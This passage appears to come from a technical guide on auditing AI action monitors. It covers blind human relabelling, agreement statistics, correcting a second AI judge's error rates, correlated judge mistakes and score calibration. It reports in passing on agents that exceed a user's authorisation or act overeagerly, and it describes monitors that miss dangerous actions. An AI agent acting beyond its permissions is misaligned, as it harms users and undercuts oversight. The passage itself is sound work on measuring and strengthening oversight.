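Many US hospitals and coding companies expect their coders to be 95% accurate. The target is an industry convention rather than a legal requirement, and its origin is unclear. How strict it is depends heavily on whether the auditor counts individual codes or whole records. If a record has ten codes and a coder gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, only about 60% of records will be entirely correct.

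The NHS in England has long audited acute hospitals against separate accuracy thresholds for main and secondary codes. The standard has been at least 90% correct for main diagnoses and main procedures and at least 80% for secondary ones, with a higher grade for 95% and 90% respectively. Separate thresholds would suit action monitors too, because a monitor that approved everything would easily pass a 95% accuracy target but fail any limit on the miss rate.

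Researchers measure coding accuracy with re-abstraction studies, in which a second coder reads the patient's record and codes it from scratch, ideally without seeing the first coder's answer. *The Accuracy of Medicare's Hospital Claims Data* (Fisher, Whaley and colleagues, 1992) used the 7,050 recoded records from the 1985 study and found that the new principal diagnosis matched the hospital's in 78.2% of cases, up from 73.2% in 1977. The comparison used only the first three digits of each code, so agreement on full codes could not have been higher. These figures are not corrected for chance agreement, but two coders who choose from thousands of codes rarely agree by luck.

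*Systematic review of discharge coding accuracy* (Burns, Rigby and colleagues, 2012) pooled 32 British studies. Median accuracy for the main diagnosis was 73.8% before 2002, when the NHS began to tie hospital payments to codes, and 96.0% afterwards. The payments may have made hospitals code more carefully. But different researchers audited different hospitals in the two periods, so some of the improvement could come from the choice of studies.

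### Applying these methods to action monitors

Blind recoding is useful for auditing action monitors because a reviewer who knows that the monitor approved an action may look for reasons to agree. An auditor can hide a medical code by covering one field, but an agent's transcript shows the monitor's decision just after the proposed action, when the command either runs or is refused. The reviewer should therefore see the transcript only up to the proposed action. Earlier blocked actions in the same session may have to stay visible if the monitor saw them too.

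CERT reviewers also assign each error to a written category, and most of the categories have a close counterpart:

| CERT category | Meaning for a claim | Counterpart for a monitor's approval |
|---|---|---|
| No documentation | The provider sent no records | The log lacks the text that the monitor read |
| Insufficient documentation | The records don't establish that the claim was payable | The log omits a message that might have given consent |
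| Medical necessity | The patient didn't need the service | The user's task didn't call for the action |
| Incorrect coding | The records support a different code | The monitor misunderstood what the command does |
| Other | Some other rule made the claim improper | The action broke some other rule in the policy |

An operator should add a category for misjudged consent, because many of auto mode's misses involved it. Separating harmful approvals from those that only broke a rule would also help. On the US government's payment accuracy site, *Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS)* gives a separate figure for "technically improper" payments, in which the right recipient got the right amount but somebody didn't follow a rule. A monitor's policy may likewise forbid an action that does no damage. Approving that action still counts as a miss, but the operator may prefer to fix the policy.

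Coding departments usually show coders their mistakes, explain the rule and audit them again later. A coder can apply the lesson to the next record, but a monitor will generally repeat the mistake until somebody changes its model, instructions or context. Any of those changes creates a new version with unknown error rates, so the second audit needs a fresh random sample. Re-running the old mistakes is still useful for checking whether the fix worked on those cases, but it can't show whether the new version makes different mistakes elsewhere.

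The two fields differ most in their rulebooks. Medical coders work from a national classification with official guidelines and regular updates, and the American Hospital Association publishes rulings on disputed cases. An agent's permission policy may be a few dozen rules in ordinary prose, which the developer can change with a software update and customers can partly rewrite. No official guideline covers whether "clean up the PR" permits a force-push. An operator could gradually build its own collection of rulings by recording how reviewers settled each disputed action, with the reason and the policy version. Until it has one, its reviewers may well disagree more often than medical coders, who disagreed about the main diagnosis in more than a fifth of the 1985 records even with a detailed national rulebook.

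## Having people relabel decisions and checking that they agree

People who wrongly flag harmless approvals inflate the estimate of a monitor's miss rate, just as an AI labeler does when it makes the same mistake. In the running example, a reviewer who recognises 90% of the misses but wrongly flags one in every 200 harmless approvals would put the miss rate at 58% instead of 17%.

A second reviewer removes most of this error, but only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If an equally accurate reviewer labels the same approvals independently and an adjudicator correctly settles every disagreement, the estimate falls to about 87 misses, close to the true 85. In a sample of 2,000 approvals, the adjudicator would settle only about 20 cases.

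### Producing a reference label

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Operation, Different Permission*, tested whether AI guardrails respect what a user has authorised. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with one operation in four contexts, two that permitted it and two that did not. Their annotation guideline gave one permitted and one forbidden example for each of 14 kinds of authorisation. Three annotators with security experience independently labelled all 200 contexts from the same text the models received. All three agreed on 186. After discussing the other 14, they overturned the majority's label in three, so a majority vote is not a full substitute for adjudication.

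A similar procedure would work for a monitor's log:

1. The operator writes down the policy, with at least one allowed and one forbidden example for each rule.
2. Someone who will not label anything shuffles the sampled approvals and blocks together, cuts each transcript off before the monitor's decision, and adds some cases with known answers.
3. Two reviewers independently label each action dangerous, harmless or "cannot tell", and cite the passage that decided it.
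4. A third reviewer, who also doesn't know the monitor's decision, settles the disagreements and the "cannot tell" cases, and checks a random sample of the rest.
5. The operator stores the final label with its reason and the policy version, and keeps the original labels.

The shuffling matters because a batch of only approvals shows labelers the monitor's verdict. The operator needs the labels from before adjudication to measure agreement, because adjudication removes the disagreements. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, calculated agreement before its third expert saw the disputed cases.

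Reviewers need the "cannot tell" option because some transcripts don't contain enough evidence. In its human check on AI judges, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) left two such cases out of its agreement figures instead of counting them as harmless. Benchmark developers can also drop disputed cases, as *LPS-Bench* (2026) did with 6 of 216 agent runs, but an auditor who does this may change the result. If reviewers couldn't settle 30 of the 85 misses and the auditor dropped them, the miss rate would appear to be 12%. It is better to report a range, as with Medicare's unknown payments.

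The known cases show whether reviewers are still paying attention. A reviewer could easily label 1,000 random approvals without seeing a dangerous one, and may stop expecting any. If the operator adds 50 known dangerous actions over a few weeks and the reviewer catches 45, the reviewer's miss rate is about 10%, with a 95% interval from 4% to 21%. The operator removes these cases before estimating anything about the monitor.

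### What happens when reviewers see the verdict

Reviewers who see a model's answer tend to adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people assign topics to quotes from community conversations, with five people labeling each quote. When people labeled one set of quotes unaided, the majority chose 40% of the topics GPT-4 had suggested. When other people could see the suggestions, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, but its F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

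The suggestions also made people agree with each other more. The share of GPT-4's suggestions that all five people chose rose from 8% to as much as 38%, so high agreement between reviewers can result from anchoring. The participants were crowdworkers doing a subjective task, and specialists may be harder to sway.

The built-in comprehension checks didn't reveal the problem. People failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who didn't. Schroeder and colleagues had chosen check questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so an operator's known cases should include some difficult ones.

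The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar tendency, automation bias, in aviation and medical diagnosis. Approval fatigue among users may be related. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people accepted more wrong AI suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A labeling form that asks for a written reason only when the reviewer contradicts the monitor could have the same effect, because it also makes disagreeing more work. The form should therefore ask for a reason either way.

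Anchoring would lower an action monitor's measured miss rate in two ways. If reviewers accepted half of the monitor's mistakes, they would recognise only about 43 of the 85 misses and would also count 199 harmless blocked actions as dangerous actions the monitor caught. The estimated miss rate would then be 6.5%.

After a reviewer has committed to a label, the monitor's reasoning may still help them notice something they overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text annotation project, showed annotators the model's output only after their first judgement. If an auditor does the same, any label a reviewer then wants to change should go to the blind adjudicator.

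### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two reviewers independently relabel 1,000 random approvals:

| | Second reviewer: dangerous | Second reviewer: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: dangerous | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 5 | 990 | 995 |
| Total | 6 | 994 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement, P, is the share of actions that both reviewers label the same way. Here it is (1 + 990) / 1,000, or 99.1%.

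The other three measures compare P with a baseline. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares that each reviewer calls dangerous (0.005 and 0.006), p for their average and N for the number of actions. Cohen's kappa is

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E), where E = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

E is the agreement we would expect if each reviewer gave out as many "dangerous" labels as they actually did, but at random. In this example E is 98.9%, which leaves little room to improve on chance, and kappa is only 0.18.

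Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. For two reviewers and two labels,

alpha = 1 − (1 − P) / D, where D = 2p(1 − p) × 2N / (2N − 1)

D is the disagreement expected if both reviewers drew their labels at random from a common pool. Alpha is also 0.18 here. It works with more than two reviewers and with missing labels, which helps when different pairs of people review different actions.

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different baseline:

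AC1 = (P − G) / (1 − G), where G = 2p(1 − p)

Gwet assumes that reviewers guess on only some items, and treats a lopsided split of labels as a sign that they rarely guess. G is about 1.1%, so AC1 is 0.99.

The same nine disagreements can therefore look like near-perfect agreement or almost no agreement. This table compares the example with two others. In the first, the reviewers assign the same number of "dangerous" labels at random. In the second, they also disagree on nine actions, but about half of the 1,000 actions are dangerous.

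| | Example | Random labels | Half dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 99.1% | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Kappa | 0.18 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Alpha | 0.18 | 0 | 0.98 |
| AC1 | 0.991 | 0.989 | 0.98 |
| Agreement on "dangerous" | 18% | 0.5% | 99% |

Raw agreement and AC1 are about as high for the reviewers in the example as for people labeling at random, because nearly every approval is harmless and both reviewers say so. Kappa and alpha are low because the reviewers agreed on only one of the ten actions that either of them called dangerous.

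The last row is what Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, call the proportion of positive agreement:

positive agreement = 2 × (both say dangerous) / (first says dangerous + second says dangerous)

This is 2 / 11, or 18%. The equivalent figure for "harmless" is 99.5%. Vanbelle and colleagues show that raw agreement is a weighted average of the two, so it mostly reflects the common label. *Clinicians' Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays* found a similar gap, with average positive agreement of 0.25 and negative agreement of 0.97. Reporting only the overall figure would hide the disagreement about the cases that determine the miss rate.

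Any measure of agreement on so few dangerous actions is very uncertain. If one reviewer had changed a single label, kappa could have been anywhere from about zero to 0.33. To measure agreement on dangerous actions precisely, the operator needs a set with many more of them, drawn from sources such as blocked actions, known cases and high-risk approvals.

Kappa from such a set won't match kappa on ordinary approvals, even if the reviewers are equally accurate on both. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Their kappa would be 0.81 on a set that is half dangerous, but 0.12 on random approvals from the running example.

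### The dispute over kappa and AC1

According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's baseline treats every label as if the reviewer had guessed. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) offers experimental support for Gwet's AC1. More than 300 people compared the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers, who knew the right answers, estimated how often pairs of people agreed by luck and subtracted this from raw agreement to get a "true" reliability. Where the answers were split 99 to 1, this "true" reliability averaged 0.56, while AC1 averaged 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

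Vach and Gerke (2023) argue in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that AC1 has the wrong baseline. That baseline, G, is the probability that two independent reviewers with the same labeling rate would disagree. As labels become more lopsided, chance agreement becomes more likely but G falls, so the same agreement rate produces a higher AC1. In their example, two reviewers each call 90% of items positive and agree on 80%, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. Kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76.

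Vach and Gerke's objection carries more weight for auditing approvals. In a 99-to-1 session of the bar experiment, people could get every rare item wrong and lose very little reliability, but an auditor cares mostly about the rare items. If the two reviewers in the worked example had not agreed on a single dangerous action, AC1 would still be 0.99.

A low kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless. Kraemer and colleagues noted in 2002 that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure when nearly all the cases are alike. The operator should publish the full two-by-two table and the positive agreement, whichever coefficient it prefers.

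Reports of AC1 should also avoid the popular verbal scale on which values above 0.8 are "almost perfect", because researchers devised it for kappa. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, two reviewers' agreement with a senior colleague was "substantial" by kappa (0.63 and 0.71) but "almost perfect" by AC1 (0.89 and 0.93), on the same data.

### How well people agree about agents

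Agreement between annotators on agent safety varies widely across published studies, partly because researchers ask them different questions. Jing and colleagues' annotators reached 0.91 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers. In *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators judged whether 2,264 actions by agents operating a computer fitted the user's task, and reached 0.84. Two annotators in *OS-Sentinel* (2025) reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on whether a phone agent's whole run was safe. Agreement was lower in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), where pairs of annotators gave the same safe or unsafe label to 128 of 160 runs (80%), and in *AURA-Eval* (2026), where pairs agreed on 89% of safety labels for 84 agent actions, with an alpha of 0.76.

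Agreement was lowest in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), in which three annotators used the same rubric to mark where somebody should intervene in a sequence of 56 agent actions. The kappas for the three pairs of annotators were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18, and the three never all flagged the same action.

Reviewers of a live log will probably agree less often than Jing and colleagues' annotators did. Those annotators read short scenarios that spelled out the permissions, and they saw all four versions together, which makes the decisive difference easier to spot. Half of the contexts were also forbidden, and an even split tends to raise kappa. *AgentBoundary* (2026) reports 98.6% agreement on whether an agent misused a tool, but this figure is harder to interpret because it has no breakdown. If misuse was rare, annotators could have reached 98.6% while disagreeing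 about most of the misuse cases.

Netflix uses disagreement among reviewers to set the standard for an AI judge. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks AI-written explanations of why Netflix recommended a title. At least three people relabel each of about 300 explanations a week. The system raises an alert if the judge's agreement with the majority label falls more than two standard deviations below the average reviewer's. This avoids penalising the judge in a week of difficult cases. However, each reviewer's own vote helps determine the majority, which inflates the reviewers' measured agreement. Inconsistent reviewing also widens the margin, which makes the test easier for the judge to pass.

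### When reviewers share a mistake

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. In the hardest version of the bar experiment, where the two longest bars differed by a single pixel, people agreed on 52% of comparisons. According to Zhao and colleagues' figures, more than a third of those agreements were on the wrong answer.

Reviewers can share a misunderstanding of the policy or of what a command does. Suppose both reviewers misread one rule in the same way and label one in a thousand harmless approvals "dangerous". In the running example, that adds 99 false misses to the 85 real ones, and kappa goes up because the reviewers now agree on more "dangerous" labels.

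Adjudicating only the disagreements won't uncover mistakes that both reviewers make. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two annotators agreed on 85.5% of 27,819 decisions to allow, warn, review or refuse. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements to adjudication, along with 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a separate model's decision differed. An auditor shouldn't use the monitor being tested to select agreed cases this way. Among actions the monitor approved, its decision differs from the reviewers' shared label only when both labeled the action dangerous. Adjudicating those cases could remove misses from the count but never add ones that both reviewers overlooked. Adjudicating a random sample of agreed labels avoids this bias, and an outside specialist is more likely to notice a shared misunderstanding than another member of the same team.

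### Ambiguous permission and careless labels

Two labelers can disagree without either being careless. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), a human annotator and an AI judge agreed on 97 of 100 labels for whether an agent exceeded its authority. In one of the other three cases, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances, and it also sent the venue, city, ticket tier and a short memo. The human considered this outside the request, while the AI judge treated the extra details as context. They agreed about what the agent had sent but not about what "show date information" covered.

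In the overeagerness audits, by contrast, a human and an AI judge disagreed because the human had misread the rubric. An adjudicator can usually tell a reviewer's mistake from an ambiguous permission by checking the passages that reviewers cite. A reviewer who overlooked a message or misread a rule will normally change the label when somebody points this out. If both reviewers have read the same message and still disagree about what it permits, the permission is probably ambiguous.

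Third, one reviewer may apply a stricter standard throughout. Vanbelle and colleagues use a teaching example in which five obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces. One calls 60% of them abnormal, and the others call 30% to 45% abnormal. Agreement between pairs averages 73%, but 88% without the outlier. An operator should compare reviewers' rates on a shared set of cases, but shouldn't assume that the outlier is wrong, because the strictest reviewer of agent actions may be the only one who understands what a command does.

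Ambiguous cases can show where the policy needs work. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a second annotator agreed with a rule-based overseer on when to intervene in an agent's work, with a kappa of 0.90. All the remaining disagreements in its human checks involved agents that asked the user a question with a spurious option, which the written policy didn't cover. An operator that finds such a gap should record a ruling for future cases and report the affected actions separately. Counting those actions as misses would overstate the monitor's miss rate, because the policy had no rule against them.

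### When the reviewers or the policy change

Reviewers' standards can shift over months as they get used to certain commands or as new people join. The measured miss rate then changes even if the monitor doesn't. Agreement within the current team may not reveal the shift, because everyone's standards may have changed in the same way.

The operator can check whether reviewers still label cases the same way by putting old cases back into the queue unmarked. Medical researchers call this an intra-observer study when the same person labels the cases both times. Giving the cases to the current team also captures the effect of new members. The cases should include borderline ones, because labels on easy cases rarely change, and should be old enough that reviewers have forgotten them.

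The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose reviewers relabel 200 old cases under the same policy and change 20 labels. If about half the changes go each way, the reviewers are inconsistent but haven't become stricter or more lenient. If 16 go from harmless to dangerous and 4 go the other way, the reviewers have probably become stricter. A split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time if their standard hadn't changed.

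In this test, as in the main audit, reviewers must use the policy that applied when the team first labeled the cases. If the policy forbade direct pushes to the main branch in June and allowed them in July, approving one in June still counts as a miss when a reviewer reads it in August. The labeling software should therefore show each action with the policy version in force at the time, including any customer changes.

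A clarification settles what an existing rule already meant, so the operator should relabel earlier cases that depended on the same point, whereas a new rule applies only from its start date. Someone outside the monitor's development team should decide whether a change is a clarification or a new rule, because operators may be tempted to call a new rule a clarification when that would turn old misses into correct approvals.

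## Relabelling with a second AI model and correcting for its errors

In the running example, 2,000 human labels a week will usually find only one or two of the 85 misses. A second AI model could label all 99,187 approvals, reading each transcript only up to the proposed action, as a human reviewer would. Its false alarms can outnumber the real misses it finds, as with automated labeling of posts, so an operator has to correct the model's count before using it.

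### Correcting for known error rates

The second model's sensitivity is the share of dangerous approvals that it flags. Its specificity is the share of harmless approvals that it leaves alone. Its flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for screening tests:

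true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the second model flags 2% of approvals and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 98.5%, the true rate is 0.005 / 0.885, or 0.56%. If its specificity is 98%, the numerator is zero, so the estimate is zero. The table applies this to the running example, where the monitor also caught 415 dangerous actions.

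| Specificity | Dangerous approvals | Estimated misses | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.12% | 1,114 | 73% |
| 98.5% | 0.56% | 560 | 57% |
| 98% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 97.5% | −0.57% | impossible | impossible |

Changing the assumed specificity by half a percentage point can make the same monitor look terrible or perfect. A specificity of 98.08% would give the true figure of 85 misses, but no realistic audit could measure specificity that finely. If human reviewers checked 2,000 harmless approvals and found that the second model had flagged 30, the 95% interval for specificity would run from 97.9% to 98.9%. Sensitivity affects the estimate much less. At a specificity of 98.5%, reducing sensitivity from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 560 misses to 632.

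Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the model's error rates. Write t for the estimated true rate, q for the flagged rate among n items, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, measured on m₁ dangerous and m₀ harmless human-labeled items. The variance of t is then approximately

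[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − t)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + t² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples. Suppose the operator measured a specificity of 98.5% on 2,000 harmless approvals and a sensitivity of 90% on 100 dangerous ones. Treating these rates as exact would give an interval of 0.47% to 0.66% of approvals. Including the uncertainty in both rates widens it to between zero and about 1.2%, or up to 1,160 misses. Uncertainty in the specificity accounts for 97% of the variance, so nearly all further human labels should go to harmless approvals.

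In Lee and colleagues' simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never did. But correction alone doesn't make the second model worth using, because the corrected estimate can still have a larger variance than an estimate from the same number of human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which its variance is smaller, and none of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, met it. In the running example, a model with 90% sensitivity would meet it only if it wrongly flagged fewer than about 6 in 10,000 harmless approvals.

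Pinterest reports its model's uncorrected estimate as long as the false positive rate is below about a tenth of the measured violation rate. Dobi and colleagues also recommend estimating the error rates on a subsample drawn the same way as the main sample, because a model may make more mistakes on risky items.

### Reusing the correction factors

Measuring sensitivity and specificity takes many human labels, so an operator will want to reuse those labels from week to week. Lee and colleagues show that this works if only the base rate changes. Dangerous actions may become twice as common, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays accurate if the second model still detects the same share of them and wrongly flags the same share of harmless actions.

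Those shares may well change when the agent does. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the resulting error:

bias = [true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J

J is the old sensitivity plus the old specificity minus one, so it is small for a poor model, and a small J magnifies any mismatch. When dangerous actions are rare, the change in specificity causes most of the error. Suppose the second model used to flag 0.1% of harmless approvals, and a new agent writes commands in an unfamiliar style that raises this to 0.2%. Using the old sensitivity and specificity, the operator would count about 110 extra misses and report a miss rate of 32% instead of 17%, even though the monitor had not got worse.

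Fiedler shows with real data that correcting two models' results with error rates measured on only one of them can reverse the comparison. On biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Fiedler had another model, Mistral Large, judge both models' reasoning, then corrected both results with error rates measured on Qwen alone. The corrected estimate put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 49 to 19 points behind. The correction failed because Mistral Large had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. When Fiedler measured error rates separately for each model, the interval included the actual difference but was too wide to show which model was better, running from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

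Sharing a correction can be unsafe even when the difference in J isn't significant. On mathematics questions, the interval for that difference included zero, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. Fiedler treats the comparison of J as a warning sign rather than a test to pass. J is also too coarse for an action monitor. A drop in specificity from 99.9% to 99.8% doubles the false positive rate but barely changes J, so an operator should compare the false positive rates directly.

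### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have many machine predictions and few measurements. To estimate the number of misses, an operator would:

1. Have the second model label every approval, with 1 for dangerous and 0 for harmless, and average the labels.
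2. Draw a random subset of the approvals and have people label it without seeing the model's answers.
3. Subtract the model's label from the human label for each action in the subset, and average the differences.
4. Add that average to the average from the first step.

Suppose the second model flags 176 approvals, as in the earlier example with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. In a random sample of 2,000 approvals, it flags four. People review the same sample, judge two of those four dangerous, and find no other dangerous approvals. The average difference between the human and model labels is −2/2,000, or −0.1%, which corresponds to −99 approvals across the whole log. The corrected estimate is 176 − 99, or 77 misses.

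The method is unbiased however bad the model is, because the random subset measures the net effect of all its mistakes. The operator must not have used the same human labels to improve the model's instructions, though, or the model will look more accurate than it is on other approvals. The approximate 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of differences/n + variance of model labels/N)

for n human labels and N model labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that survey statisticians already knew the basic formula as the difference estimator.

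A poor model can still make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. In the running example, the second model misses 8 or 9 of the 85 dangerous approvals and wrongly flags 99 harmless ones, so it disagrees with a correct reviewer about 108 times, more than the 85 misses the operator is trying to count. Lowering its false positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the disagreements to about 18 and, with 2,000 human labels, cut the standard error from 73 misses to 30.

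A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the model's labels by a weight between zero, which ignores them, and one, which gives the original method. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the right weight guarantees a variance no larger than that of human labels alone. The best weight here is about 0.44. A sample with one or two misses can't establish that weight, so the operator should set it from earlier weeks' labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels such an audit needs.

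Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods and proved that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples when the human labels are a random subset. Rogan-Gladen is better when the human labels come from a different dataset. For example, if they came from a validation set in which half the actions were dangerous, prediction-powered inference would be badly biased, but Rogan-Gladen would still work if the model's error rates were the same on both sets.

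An operator can do better than either method by using the second model's flags to choose which approvals people review. If reviewers check all 176 flagged approvals and a random sample of 1,824 others, false alarms no longer add any error.

| Use of 2,000 human labels | Standard error of estimated misses |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, with sensitivity known exactly | 78 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 73 |
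| Human labels alone, random sample | 65 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | 51 |
| Every flagged approval, plus a random sample of the rest | 21 |

This is stratified sampling with the second model's flags as the risk score, and it has the same weakness as before. About 85% of the time, the sample of unflagged approvals will contain no misses. The operator would then estimate 76 or 77 misses, but by the rule of three the unflagged approvals could contain up to 163 more. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a more flexible version, in which people are more likely to label items where the model is uncertain, and inverse-probability weights correct for the uneven selection. It also lets operators check the results repeatedly as labels come in, which ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for.

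### When the second model makes the monitor's mistakes

The operator has to measure the second model's sensitivity on actions that the monitor approved. A dangerous action that the monitor missed may be hard for any model to detect, particularly one related to the monitor. Measuring sensitivity on a general set of dangerous actions will probably give too high a figure.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The three provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges. Using models from different companies hardly helped, since the error correlation was 0.42 between leading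 models from different companies and 0.40 between three versions of Gemini.

A correlation of 0.56 would make an audit seriously underestimate the monitor's miss rate. Suppose the second model recognises 90% of all 500 dangerous actions in the running example. It would flag about 76 of the monitor's 85 misses if the two models' errors were independent, but only 45 with a correlation of 0.56. An operator who removed the false alarms and corrected for a sensitivity of 90% would then estimate 50 misses and a miss rate of 11%, when the true rate is 17%. The correlation in a real audit could be higher or lower than 0.56, because choosing between two answers is a different task from judging an agent's actions.

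Random human labels protect against this bias. Prediction-powered inference remains unbiased, and so does checking every flag plus a random sample of the rest, but both become less precise. In this case, the second design's standard error would rise from 21 misses to 46.

Adding more models is a weaker remedy. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, and scored them against the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so unanimous panels may do better on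 clearer cases.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes didn't help Kohli much, and they also use up human labels. Seven models that each answer yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes, and an operator can't estimate from a handful of known misses how often each pattern indicates danger. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, found that simpler ways of combining votes had lower error than a full table of patterns in 16 of 20 comparisons.

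Models of different ability may complement each other better. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. But the small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and a weak model's false alarms would overwhelm a search for rare misses. Such a model would be more useful for choosing which extra approvals people should read than for counting misses.

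An operator also shouldn't assume that an approval is safe because both models accept it. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) examined a triage system with two AI agents and found that both were wrong 3.5 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. After a cautious override, the agents agreed in 91% of the remaining cases where the system dangerously underestimated a risk, so sending only disagreements to people would have missed those cases. Agreement is even weaker evidence of safety if the second model sees the monitor's verdict, because it may repeat that verdict.

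### Testing a monitor's risk scores

If a monitor gives numerical scores, the operator can also use the relabelled actions to check them. This check needs human labels from across the whole range of scores, including blocked actions, because the second model's false alarms would otherwise make low-scoring actions look more dangerous than they are.

A reliability diagram groups actions by score and plots the share that were dangerous against the average score in each group. For a calibrated monitor, the points lie near the diagonal. Each reviewed action must count in proportion to its sampling weight, which is the number of actions it represents. Suppose 1,000 actions have scores near 10%, and the second model flagged 100 of them. Reviewers label 50 flagged actions and find 30 dangerous, then label 50 unflagged ones and find 2. The unweighted share is 32%, which makes the monitor seem to badly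 understate the risk. Weighting each flagged action by 2 and each unflagged one by 18 gives an estimate of 30 × 2 + 2 × 18 = 96 dangerous actions in 1,000, or 9.6%, so the scores are about right.

The Brier score is the weighted average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for a harmless one. Lower is better, but when dangerous actions are rare, even a useless monitor can score well. In the running example, a monitor that gave every action a risk of 0.5% would have a Brier score of 0.005. The operator should therefore report how much the monitor improves on that baseline.

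The calibration intercept and slope show how the scores are wrong. The operator converts each score s to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and fits a weighted logistic regression:

log-odds of danger = intercept + slope × log-odds of score

Perfect calibration gives an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In the earlier example where the number of dangerous actions halved, the slope remains 1 and the intercept becomes ln(0.5), or −0.69. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a stated risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a stated risk of 1% corresponds to an actual risk of 9%.

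Researchers often report expected calibration error instead. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) defines it as the average gap between the mean score and the observed rate across ten equal score ranges, weighted by the number of cases in each range. Nearly all of an action monitor's cases are harmless and have low scores, so the high scores barely affect the average. Suppose the monitor gave all 813 blocked actions a risk of 90%, when only 51% were dangerous, and gave every approved action a risk of 0.1%. Its expected calibration error would be only 0.3 percentage points, although its scores for blocked actions were almost 40 points too high.

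*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) gives the same explanation for medical data in which positive cases are rare. *TCE* (2023) reports that several models had small calibration errors on a severely imbalanced dataset, although a statistical test indicated that none was well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a study of models that screen for unsafe content, also measures the share of cases that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. For an action monitor, the most useful version of this measure would count dangerous actions that the monitor gave a risk below 10%.

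### Repairing the scores

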